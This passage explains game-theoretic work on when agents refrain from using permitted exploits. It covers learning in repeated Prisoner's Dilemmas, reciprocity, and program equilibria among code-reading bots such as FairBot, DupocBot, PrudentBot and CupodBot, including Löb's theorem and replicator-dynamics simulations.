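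*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to agents that learn. Two players repeatedly face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Each player's strategy is a set of probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Occasionally, a player tries a slightly altered strategy and decides whether to keep it.

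A selfish learner keeps the change if it raises her own payoff. A player using the alternative rule, which McAvoy and colleagues call *fairness-mediated team learning*, judges some changes by whether they raise the pair's total payoff and others by whether they narrow the gap between the two players' payoffs. The larger the gap, the more weight she gives to narrowing it.

McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations from random starting strategies. When both players learned selfishly, only about 6% of the runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one player used the fair rule, most runs ended in cooperation. The fair learner begins by cooperating now and then, which lowers its score. But its cooperation depends on what its partner does, and eventually the selfish partner scores highest by cooperating too.

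McAvoy and colleagues then treated the two learning rules as competing types in replicator dynamics, using their average payoffs after a given number of learning steps. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over. With somewhat more, whichever rule was common enough could keep the other out. After about 60 steps, fair learning spread even from a starting share of one in a thousand. In all the games they studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as her fair partner, yet selfish learning could go extinct because selfish learners do badly with one another, while a fair learner improves her partner's result.

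McAvoy and colleagues also tested a learner who cared only about the pair's total payoff. When her partner was selfish, she tended to end up cooperating whatever the partner did, while the partner defected. Learners who followed the fair rule avoided this because they also tried to limit large gaps in payoff, so the fair rule is not a form of unconditional restraint.

The study has other limits. The evolutionary contest included only two rules, so it doesn't show that the fair rule could resist every newcomer. Partners stayed together for many rounds and could tell whether a change of strategy would help. The researchers also tuned the rule's tolerance of unequal payoffs to each game, though they report similar results with a single setting. Selfish learning could survive in some games where selfish pairs already reached an efficient result.

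Human players may resist exploitation out of a sense of fairness. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had students play against computer programs without telling them that their opponents weren't human. Extortionate programs always earned at least as much as the human, while generous programs never earned more. The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did.

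McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's two most extreme versions, in which cooperating brought the students the same financial benefit. In both, students cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time against the generous program but only 33.3% against the extortionate one. The experiment had only 60 participants, 28 of them in these two versions.

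Software may not retaliate in the same way. McAvoy and colleagues note that the difference in cooperation disappears when people know beforehand that they face a computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) ranked the two strategies the other way round in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. An agent built only to maximise its payoff would have no reason to punish unfairness at its own expense, unless doing so increased its payoff later.

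Losing each meeting also matters more if the winner gets a bonus. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion persists under such a bonus. A market in which the higher earner in each contest takes over the loser's customers would have the same effect, since it adds to T.

### Repeated play

Agents that meet repeatedly can protect restraint by making it depend on their partner's past behavior. Suppose that after each meeting, the same two agents meet again with probability λ. A *reciprocator* refrains until her partner exploits, then exploits in every later meeting. When two reciprocators meet, each expects a total payoff of 2/(1 − λ). A literalist who meets a reciprocator gets 3 the first time and 0 after that. Reciprocators therefore resist literalists if 2/(1 − λ) > 3, or λ > 1/3.

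That condition is harder to satisfy than it looks because it assumes an open-ended future. If both agents know which meeting will be the last, neither has a reason to show restraint in it. What they do in the next-to-last meeting then can't influence the last one, so they have no reason to show restraint there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* gives mutual defection as the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known.

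Reciprocators also have to recognise a partner and remember what it did. They can misread its moves, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes how errors undermine tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. One mistaken defection can set off a long series of retaliations. Permitted exploits make such mistakes more likely, since agents may disagree about a rule's purpose. A more forgiving strategy can help. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies, which forgive some defections, did well in all but very small evolving populations.

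Large anonymous mechanisms often lack the conditions for reciprocity. If a thousand agents meet in random pairs, an agent has a 1 in 999 chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row. A family might enter a school lottery only once or twice, and it cannot see how other families ranked the schools. Even when participants know who used an exploit, they may be unable to punish that agent alone. McAvoy and colleagues point out that in a group, a player can withhold cooperation only from everyone at once, which also hurts those who cooperated.

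### What unconditional restraint needs

Agents that always refrain can live safely among reciprocators as long as reciprocators remain common enough to keep literalists out. When no literalist is present, the two kinds behave identically and earn the same, so selection doesn't remove either. Suppose λ is 0.9, so that a pair meets ten times on average. An agent of either kind then expects a total of 20 from a partner who refrains. A literalist gets 30 from a partner who always refrains but only 3 from a reciprocator, who retaliates. If more than about 63% of the population refrains unconditionally, the literalist averages more than 20 and can spread.

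Without such neighbours, unconditional restraint survives only if exploiters do worse against each other than restrained agents do against exploiters, or if restrained agents meet one another often enough to gain more from restraint than they lose. A designer can also change the rules before literalists take over. In the growth calculation, literalists who start at 1% of the population make up about 7% after two units of time and half after 4.6. If none of these conditions holds, unconditional restraint dies out once a literalist arrives, because agents that refrain whatever others do give literalists no reason to refrain in return.

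## Making restraint conditional on the other agent's source code

A reciprocator learns how a partner behaves by meeting it repeatedly. Programs that can read each other's source code before acting can learn this sooner. A program can then show restraint towards a partner it meets only once and still protect itself against literalists.

### Program games

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs a move, here either to refrain or to exploit. The moves determine the payoffs as before. A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by replacing only its own program.

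Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, mainly for software that trades over the internet. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a similar model in 2010 and applied it to commitments between institutions, such as legal contracts. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the two. Tennenholtz's programs may make random choices when they run. In the 2010 model, the programs behave predictably, but players may choose among them at random and may keep their code private.

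Both papers contain a *folk theorem*, a result about which payoffs an equilibrium can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's version. An equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. With the standard payoffs, a player can always secure 0 by exploiting. Mutual restraint gives each player 2, so some program equilibrium produces it.

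The theorem also allows equilibria other than mutual restraint. Mutual exploitation is still an equilibrium, and so are some lopsided arrangements. For example, one player might always refrain while the other exploits half the time, which gives them payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. To enforce any of these outcomes, each player submits a program that plays its agreed part if the other player has submitted the agreed program, and otherwise exploits.

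### Refraining only towards exact copies

The simplest restrained program compares the two texts:

```
if the other program's code is identical to mine:
    refrain
otherwise:
    exploit
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the name CliqueBot for a program that refrains from exploiting only exact copies of itself, and trace it to work from the 1980s. Two copies refrain and earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot exploits it and that player gets at most 0, so the pair of copies is a program equilibrium. Against a literalist (in this section, a program that always exploits), CliqueBot also exploits, and both get 0.

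CliqueBot's weakness is that it checks a program's text and ignores what the program does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot exploits a version of itself that differs by a single comment. CliqueBots from different authors would therefore treat one another as literalists. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to examine each one in advance.

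### Refraining after a proof

A program could instead run the other program and copy its move. If both programs do this, though, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem with FairBot, which searches for a proof:

```
if there is a proof that the other program refrains when it meets me:
    refrain
otherwise:
    exploit
```

FairBot needs a *sound* proof system, one that proves only true statements. Such a system cannot prove that a literalist refrains, so FairBot exploits literalists. More generally, no program can exploit FairBot while FairBot refrains. But FairBot refrains towards a program that always refrains.

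When two FairBots meet, both refrain. This outcome is harder to predict because each refrains only if it can prove that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what would happen with a version of FairBot that has a limited proof search. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and both programs would exploit.

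Suppose Ada and Ben each write their own version of FairBot. Let A be the statement that Ada's program shows restraint towards Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's shows restraint towards Ada's. Both programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, arithmetic can express the claim that a statement has a proof. The notation □X means "there is a proof of X".

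Ben's program refrains if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. A proof that both programs refrain contains a proof about each of them, so if such a proof exists, both refrain. With C standing for "both programs refrain", this means that

□C → C

Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove □X → X, it can also prove X. Peano arithmetic can prove □C → C simply from the text of the two programs, so it can prove C, and both programs find the proof they need. Applied to C, the argument behind the theorem runs as follows:

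1. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if there is a proof of this sentence, then both programs refrain". In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → C.
2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. It gives a proof of □Ψ → C, since the two are equivalent. Checking the proof of Ψ, line by line, also gives a proof of □Ψ. Together these make a proof of C. Therefore □Ψ → □C.
3. The programs guarantee that □C → C. Combined with step 2, this gives □Ψ → C.
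4. But □Ψ → C is equivalent to Ψ, so the steps so far amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since a proof of Ψ exists, step 3 gives C. Both programs refrain.

Because the sentence Ψ refers to itself, the programs avoid an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which X is a contradiction.

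One cannot use the same argument to prove that two FairBots exploit each other. FairBot exploits when its search fails, and a proof that the other program exploits would not change what FairBot does. Mutual exploitation is therefore not self-fulfilling in the way mutual restraint is.

### Limited searches

A search through all possible proofs may never end, so FairBot as written isn't a usable program. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with proofs limited to *k* characters. If *k* is 10, DupocBot can't prove even that an agent that always refrains will refrain, so it exploits that agent. Critch and colleagues think a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be plenty to prove a simple fact like this.

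A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two DupocBots refrain towards each other once *k* is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified the result in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. The theorem guarantees that a large enough *k* exists but doesn't give its value. Checking strings in alphabetical order would also take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order. If the owners arrange for their programs to try the right proof first, both searches end almost at once.

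Two DupocBots form a program equilibrium because if any other program replaces one of them, the remaining DupocBot refrains only if the replacement does, so the replacement's owner gets at most 2. The result also holds with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a version that refrains with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program refrains with probability at least *q*. Two such programs both refrain with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 95%.

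DupocBot can still exploit programs that would have refrained. It refrains only if it can prove, within its limit, that the other program will refrain, and a restrained program's code may be too tangled for that proof. Cooper and colleagues raise the same difficulty about large neural networks, since it may be impossible to prove anything about their behaviour.

### Exploiting those who always refrain

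Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot's restraint towards unconditional refrainers as a waste, because FairBot could earn 3 from them instead of 2. Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds another test:

```
if there is a proof that the other program refrains when it meets me
and a proof that it exploits when it meets a literalist:
    refrain
otherwise:
    exploit
```

An unconditional refrainer fails PrudentBot's added test because it refrains towards literalists too. PrudentBot therefore exploits it, as it does literalists, but refrains towards FairBot and its own copy. Barasz and colleagues prove that, within the family of proof-based programs they study, a program must check how the other program treats a third party if it is to both reach mutual restraint with FairBot and exploit unconditional refrainers.

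The added test needs a stronger proof system than Peano arithmetic. Showing that FairBot exploits a literalist requires showing that FairBot's proof search fails, and Peano arithmetic can never prove that a search for one of its own proofs fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that a statement has no proof would also prove the system consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PrudentBot therefore runs the added test in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

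A program with a limited search may not be able to use that solution. As Duclaux and colleagues explain, a bounded PrudentBot has to prove within *k* characters that another search of *k* characters fails, and nobody knows whether such proofs are short enough. If they are, two bounded PrudentBots refrain towards each other, as do a bounded PrudentBot and a DupocBot; otherwise, both pairs exploit. A bounded PrudentBot certainly exploits programs that refrain unconditionally, but it is uncertain whether it refrains towards other programs that search for proofs.

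### Running the other program

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018):

```
with probability ε:
    refrain
otherwise:
    run the other program on my code and copy its move
```

The small probability ε (epsilon) prevents an endless chain of simulations. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program refrains without simulating its opponent. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each program further up the chain, until both players refrain. If ε is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

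The simulating program shows restraint toward a literalist with probability ε, so the literalist earns 3ε on average and the simulating program loses ε. With ε at 5%, the literalist averages 0.15, while its owner could have earned 2 by submitting a restrained program. Restraint remains the best reply as long as ε is below 2/3.

Simulation also works on programs that are too complicated to prove anything about, provided one can run them.

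### The burden of proof

DupocBot exploits unless it finds a proof of restraint. One can reverse the burden of proof, as Critch and colleagues do with CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
if there is a proof, at most k characters long,
that the other program exploits when it meets me:
    exploit
otherwise:
    refrain
```

CupodBot exploits only after proving that the other program exploits, so it never takes advantage of one that refrains. This makes it look more generous, but two CupodBots with large enough limits exploit each other. Mutual exploitation is now the self-fulfilling statement, because a proof that both exploit would make both exploit, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that each can find such a proof within its limit.

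The table shows each program's move against three others, assuming that the bounded programs have large limits and that PrudentBot's search is unlimited.

| | Against a literalist | Against an unconditional refrainer | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Exploits | Exploits | Refrains |
| **DupocBot** | Exploits | Refrains | Refrains |
| **PrudentBot** | Exploits | Exploits | Refrains |
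| **Oesterheld's program** | Exploits, except with probability ε | Refrains | Refrains |
| **CupodBot** | Exploits | Refrains | Exploits |

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot would exploit CupodBot, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests they make opposite moves. But an ordinary proof system might not treat "refrain" and "exploit" alike, and one proof might be slightly longer than its mirror image.

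Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 for a proof system designed so that swapping the symbols for the two moves throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. When DupocBot and CupodBot meet with the same search limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would exploit even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot refrains, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, and each program falls back on its default. CupodBot refrains and loses 1, while DupocBot, having found no proof that CupodBot refrains, exploits and earns 3.

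Owners can easily misjudge how such programs will behave. Critch and colleagues also described one that exploits if it can prove the statement "if I refrain, the other program exploits". They expected it to refrain against a program that always refrains. Duclaux and colleagues showed that it exploits every program if its proof-search limit is large enough. Once it proves the statement, it exploits, which makes the "if" part false, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true in logic. The statement is therefore again self-fulfilling, whatever the other program does.

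Critch and colleagues warn that if an organisation trusts others only because it knows little about them, openness may set off mutual suspicion. They advise institutions to adopt DupocBot's policy before revealing their inner workings. Two organisations with that policy could inspect each other and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would be true without a court to enforce it, because each side cooperates once it has good reason to expect the same of the other. The comparison with human institutions is an analogy, and the theorems don't show that people or committees would reason this way.

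### Whether differently written programs recognise each other

Two FairBots can exercise restraint towards each other even if they use different programming languages and proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that their axioms can even contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common core that is strong enough for Löb's argument.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examined whether programs built on different principles also reach mutual restraint. He compared DupocBot, PrudentBot, his own simulating program and CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues that refrains if it can prove that its own restraint implies the other program's restraint. Every pair reaches mutual restraint, with one condition on PrudentBot, and every pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot does not reach mutual restraint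 with any of the four.

The pairing of DupocBot with the simulating program shows why. DupocBot refrains if there is a proof that the simulating program refrains. If DupocBot refrains, the simulating program is certain to refrain too, either by chance or by copying DupocBot. So if there is a proof that the simulating program refrains, it refrains, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

PrudentBot's condition arises because the simulating program occasionally refrains from exploiting a literalist. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires proof that the other program exploits literalists with at least a chosen probability. If ε is 5%, the simulating program exploits them 95% of the time. A PrudentBot with a 90% threshold refrains from exploiting it, but one with a 99% threshold exploits it, and the simulating program then exploits that PrudentBot 95% of the time. Two owners who both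 want restraint can therefore end up with almost none because one set the threshold too high.

Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length, so the unsolved question about the bounded PrudentBot affects his results too. All these results also assume that the owners agree on which move is the exploit. If Ada thinks a move defeats the purpose of the rules and Ben thinks it is fair play, Ada's program may read Ben's correctly and still retaliate against him, even though he meant to refrain from exploits.

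### Many players

With two players, a program that exploits in return hurts only the program that provoked it. In a larger group, if the exploit harms everyone, retaliation can also hurt programs that did nothing to provoke it.

Suppose ten agents share a mechanism. When one agent refrains, it loses 1 and each of the other nine gains 1/3, so the others gain 3 in total, as in the two-player table. Each agent gets 2 if all ten refrain and 0 if all ten exploit. A single literalist among nine agents that always refrain gets 3, and the others get 1.67 each.

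The strictest conditional rule is to refrain only if all the others do. Löb's argument still works when all ten programs follow this rule, since a proof that all ten refrain would make all ten refrain. This is a program equilibrium, because an owner who replaces a restrained program with a literalist gets 0 instead of 2. A group of owners cannot all gain by switching together either, because the remaining programs would exploit and the group would average less than 2. But if even one program is a literalist, perhaps because of a bug or a stubborn owner, the other nine also exploit and everyone gets 0.

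Under a more forgiving threshold rule, each restrained program refrains as long as no more than one other agent exploits. Nine such programs keep refraining alongside one literalist, but they earn 1.67 each while the literalist earns 3. If all ten agents refrain, each earns 2, and any owner can raise that to 3 by switching to a literalist, because the other nine programs will still refrain. After one switch, a second would make all the remaining programs exploit too, so the other nine owners do best to keep theirs restrained, and the group tends to end up with one exploiter.

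Thresholds work badly if they differ too much. Suppose the nine restrained programs tolerate 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 exploiters. The program that tolerates none responds to the literalist by exploiting too, which makes two exploiters. That is too many for the program that tolerates one, and each remaining program follows in turn until all ten exploit, although eight of the nine restrained programs would have tolerated the original literalist.

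A targeted rule avoids these problems if agents can exploit one another individually. Suppose each agent deals separately with each of the other nine, and each dealing carries a ninth of the standard payoffs. Restrained programs can then avoid exploiting one another and exploit only the literalist.

| Rule that the nine restrained programs follow | Each restrained program gets | The literalist gets |
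|---|---|---|
| **Refrain only if all others refrain** | 0 | 0 |
| **Refrain if at most one other exploits** | 1.67 | 3 |
| **Exploit only the exploiter** | 1.78 | 0 |

Many exploits cannot be directed only at agents that use them. If a shopkeeper occupies a parking bay because her neighbour does, she takes the space from customers of every shop. In the Boston school mechanism, a family that ranks schools strategically may well take a seat from a family that ranked them honestly.

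Agents that can target their punishment still have to know whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each refrain, which gives each of the three players 3, or exploit, which gives the exploiter 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 between players 2 and 3, in either direction. If nobody exploits and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6.

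When player 2 exploits, it gets 11 if the others do nothing and still gets 8 if player 1 fines it. Its payoff falls to 5, below the 6 it started with, only if player 1 fines it and player 3 also exploits. The punishment therefore requires player 3 to exploit, and player 1 has to work out which of the two exploited first. If player 1 fines player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11.

Oesterheld's original program cannot handle three players. If it simulates both of the other players, each simulation may start two more, and the number can grow without end. If it simulates one player at random and sees that player exploit, it cannot tell whether the player exploited first or was punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues propose giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game they simulate. Each program can then see the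 whole history of those rounds, including who exploited first. Such programs can reach any payoffs that leave every player strictly above the level it could secure alone. The method still works in the three-player example without shared random numbers, but Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation cannot produce every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem without them.

### Whether exploiting exploiters respects the spirit

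All the programs in this section use permitted exploits in some circumstances, so none of them strictly keeps to the spirit of the rules. But when two DupocBots meet, neither uses the exploit, and the mechanism works as its designer intended. Because these programs retaliate, they also give other owners a reason to submit restrained programs, which an unconditionally restrained program does not.

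A program that exploits a literalist gets 0 instead of −1, so it is protecting itself. Under Heath's distinction between excuse and justification, the literalist's conduct may excuse this. The excuse doesn't cover exploiting an agent that refrains. DupocBot sometimes exploits such an agent, as it does CupodBot, because it can't find a proof that the agent will refrain. PrudentBot can exploit an agent even after proving that it will refrain.

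Critch and colleagues suggest, in defence of PrudentBot, that it might drive unconditional refrainers out of a population and so leave literalists with no one to exploit. This has some merit because a large enough share of unconditional refrainers can let literalists spread even among reciprocators. But PrudentBot's owner also gains an extra 1 each time the program meets an unconditional refrainer, and a literalist could offer the same defence. PrudentBot uses the exploit whenever it can do so without losing the other program's restraint, so it comes close to being a literalist in the original, broader sense.

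CupodBot is arguably the fairest to individual agents, because it never exploits one that refrains, but it cannot reach mutual restraint with its own copy. Oesterheld's program comes closest to achieving both. It always refrains towards an agent that always refrains, it reaches mutual restraint with its copy, and literalists exploit it only with probability ε.

Retaliation is much harder to defend when the exploit harms only outsiders, as in Chassang's farming economy. A literalist then gains nothing from a partner's restraint, so the partner can't deter it by threatening to withdraw that restraint. Two DupocBots would get −1 each, and either owner could do better by submitting a literalist. By Tennenholtz's theorem, no program equilibrium here includes mutual restraint, since each player can secure 0 alone. Similarly, a factory that responds to a rival's pollution by polluting too gives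 the rival no reason to stop and exposes the public to more smoke.

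## Which programs survive when all can read each other

Two DupocBots form a program equilibrium, but an owner rarely knows which program the next partner will run. In a market with many owners, a program faces a mix of others, and the mix changes as owners copy whichever program earns the most. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this process with eight programs that could read one another's code, using the standard payoffs.

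### Eight programs in one population

Four of the programs are the unconditional refrainer, the literalist, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run their opponent against test partners before choosing a move:

- TitForTatBot runs the other program against an unconditional refrainer and copies its move.
- DBot runs the other program against a literalist and does the opposite.
- OBot refrains only if the other program refrains towards both an unconditional refrainer and a literalist.
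- EBot exploits any program that refrains towards a literalist. Otherwise, it refrains if the other program refrains towards an unconditional refrainer or towards a program that mirrors its partner.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left, provided that the proof-based programs have large enough search limits.

| | Refrainer | Literalist | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
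|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refrainer** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Literalist** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

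DupocBot earns at least as much as any other program against five of the eight opponents. The exceptions are the unconditional refrainer and TitForTatBot, which other programs can exploit for a payoff of 3, and OBot, which refrains only towards unconditional refrainers.

DBot and EBot both refrain towards DupocBot if it exploits them, but DupocBot can prove that they refrain only by proving that one of its own searches fails. As with the bounded PrudentBot, nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the limit. The table's results for DupocBot against these two bots assume that it doesn't.

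If owners can choose among the programs at random, the game has many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues list 21 "extreme" ones, from which one can construct all the others. They fall into three groups, and within each group either player can use any of the mixtures shown.

| Both programs refrain | Mixtures that a player may use | Extreme equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Always** | DupocBot alone; 2/3 refrainer and 1/3 DupocBot; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DupocBot; 2/3 refrainer, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot | 16 |
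| **In 11 of 18 meetings** | 1/2 refrainer, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 |
| **Never** | Literalist alone; 2/3 literalist and 1/3 OBot | 4 |

Every mixture in the top row includes DupocBot, which is needed to keep out both literalists and OBots. Suppose a share *u* of the population are unconditional refrainers, a share *t* are TitForTatBots, and the rest are DupocBots. All of them earn 2. A literalist who enters earns 3*u*, and an OBot earns 2*u* + 3*t*. Keeping out the literalist requires *u* to be at most 2/3. At that limit, keeping out the OBot requires *t* to be at most 2/9, so DupocBots must make up at least 1/9 of the population.

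Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting mixtures at random and applied replicator dynamics to each to find out which equilibrium the population would reach. All 1,000 ended with every program refraining. DupocBots survived in every run, and unconditional refrainers and TitForTatBots both survived with them in 955. Literalists earn 3 from unconditional refrainers and DBots but nothing from the other programs or from one another. In an even mixture of all eight programs, they average 0.75, compared with about 1.9 for DupocBots and 1.03 for the whole population.

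### How much depends on the list of programs

Full restraint was also the only result when Duclaux and colleagues removed CupodBot. They then added two "trolls" to the original eight programs, one that refrains towards every program except DupocBot and one that refrains towards every program except CupodBot. Only 97.5% of the 1,000 starting populations then reached full restraint, and 23 were still exploiting almost universally when the simulation ended. The troll aimed at DupocBot gives literalists 3 per meeting and DupocBot nothing. DupocBots can become so rare that they hardly ever meet each other, and without those meetings they do no better than literalists. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, every population reached full restraint again, because the troll isn't programmed to target CIMCIC.

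The unproved cases matter about as much. If DupocBot can find the missing proofs, it reaches mutual restraint with both DBot and EBot. In that case, 95.9% of the populations reached full restraint, and the remaining 41 were still exploiting at the end.

These percentages come from randomly drawn mixtures of programs, which seldom resemble a market where exploitation is already normal. With eight programs and all mixtures equally likely, literalists start with a majority in only 1 in 128. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how restraint fares in a varied population than of how it would enter an exploiting one.

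### When the checks disappear

A population of only DupocBots keeps out literalists but not unconditional refrainers. When no literalists are present, DupocBots and unconditional refrainers earn the same, so their shares can drift by chance. An owner may also remove a DupocBot's check if it has never caught a literalist.

Once the share of unconditional refrainers, *u*, exceeds 2/3, literalists can spread. If owners copy one another at random, a single unconditional refrainer among *N* agents has about a 1.5/*N* chance of spreading to that share before all its copies disappear. That is 1.5% in a population of 100 and far less in a large market, but new unconditional refrainers can keep appearing.

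The literalists' success is temporary if some DupocBots remain. Let *x* be the literalists' share and *d* the DupocBots' share. The average payoffs are then:

- unconditional refrainer: 2 − 3*x*
- DupocBot: 2 − 2*x*
- literalist: 3*u*

DupocBots earn *x* more than unconditional refrainers because they lose nothing when they meet a literalist. As literalists spread, DupocBots therefore gradually replace the unconditional refrainers that literalists exploit. Literalists earn more than DupocBots only while *u* is greater than 2*d*, that is, while more than two thirds of the restrained agents refrain unconditionally.

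Suppose a population begins with 90% unconditional refrainers, 9% DupocBots and 1% literalists. Under replicator dynamics, literalists peak at about 71% after ten units of time. By then, DupocBots outnumber unconditional refrainers, and literalists start to decline until they disappear, leaving about 94% DupocBots and 6% unconditional refrainers. The population can then resist literalists until drift removes enough of the DupocBots. If no DupocBots remain when literalists arrive, literalists take over.

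Duclaux and colleagues' programs do not include PrudentBot. It could prevent the drift by driving out unconditional refrainers, as Critch and colleagues suggest, as long as it and DupocBot refrain towards each other.

### The cost of reading code

Suppose now that each inspection lowers the inspecting program's payoff by *c*, perhaps because it takes computing time or causes delay. In a fully restrained population, a DupocBot then earns 2 − *c*, while an unconditional refrainer still earns 2. Selection therefore favours unconditional refrainers, which no longer need luck to spread. Two DupocBots also stop being a program equilibrium, since either owner could gain *c* by dropping the check.

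Checking a partner's program also puts restrained agents at a disadvantage in a population of literalists. A lone DupocBot loses *c* finding out that its partner will exploit, so it scores −*c* while the literalists score 0. If DupocBots make up a share *d* of the population, they score 2*d* − *c*, so they can grow only if *d* is above *c*/2. When *c* is 0.1, they need to start at more than 5% of the population.

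When all three types are present, checking adds *x* to an agent's payoff and subtracts *c*, so it is worthwhile only if literalists are common enough. When *c* is 0.1, the three types have equal payoffs if the population is 10% literalists, a third DupocBots, and 57% unconditional refrainers. This balance is unstable. Any disturbance grows into wider swings until DupocBots become too rare to recover and literalists take over permanently.

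Replicator dynamics eventually lead to that result from almost any starting mixture of these three types, even if checking takes little effort. Literalists may stay scarce for a long time first, and most of the checks disappear during that time. If new literalists keep arriving, they start to spread while about a third of the population still checks, which gives DupocBots a better chance of recovering. Owners can also reduce the effort of checking, for example by telling their programs which proof to try first, as Critch and colleagues suggest.

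### How restraint can enter an exploiting population

Even with no penalty for reading programs, DupocBots spread slowly among literalists. They gain only when they meet one another, so their share *d* grows at the rate 2*d*²(1 − *d*). They need about 51 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to half. Literalists entering a population of unconditional refrainers need only 4.6 units for the same growth.

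In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson described another way for restraint to get started, which he called the "secret handshake". A few newcomers send a signal that nobody else in the population uses. They refrain from exploiting anyone who returns it and exploit everyone else. If the newcomers make up a share *m* of the population, they average 2*m* and the literalists get 0. The newcomers never lose to a literalist, and recognising a signal may take much less work than analysing a program.

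But other agents can learn the signal. An impostor that sends it and then exploits gets 3 from each newcomer, while the newcomers get only 2 from one another and lose 1 to the impostor. Impostors therefore spread, and the population returns to exploitation. A later group could start again with a new signal, but it would be just as easy to copy.

CliqueBot uses its whole program as a kind of handshake. An impostor can't copy the program and behave differently, because two programs with the same code treat the same partner alike (unless they make random choices). An impostor can deceive a program that compares only the first few lines by copying those lines and changing the rest. DupocBot is as hard to deceive as CliqueBot, because it ignores signals and looks for a proof of what the other program will do. However, this check takes more computation, and if reading programs lowers an agent's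 payoff, DupocBot needs a larger group to start with.

### Programs that people wrote

In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Alex Mennen (2013) reported on a contest between 21 programs that could read each other's source code. Each pair met once. The top three entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the other program's code and chose at random, though the winner favoured exploiting.

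Random programs could beat ones that simulated their opponents, because a random program might refrain in the simulation and then exploit in the actual game. They also benefited from luck. Three entries that always refrained behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, those three averaged about 26 each, and the original winner dropped to third place.

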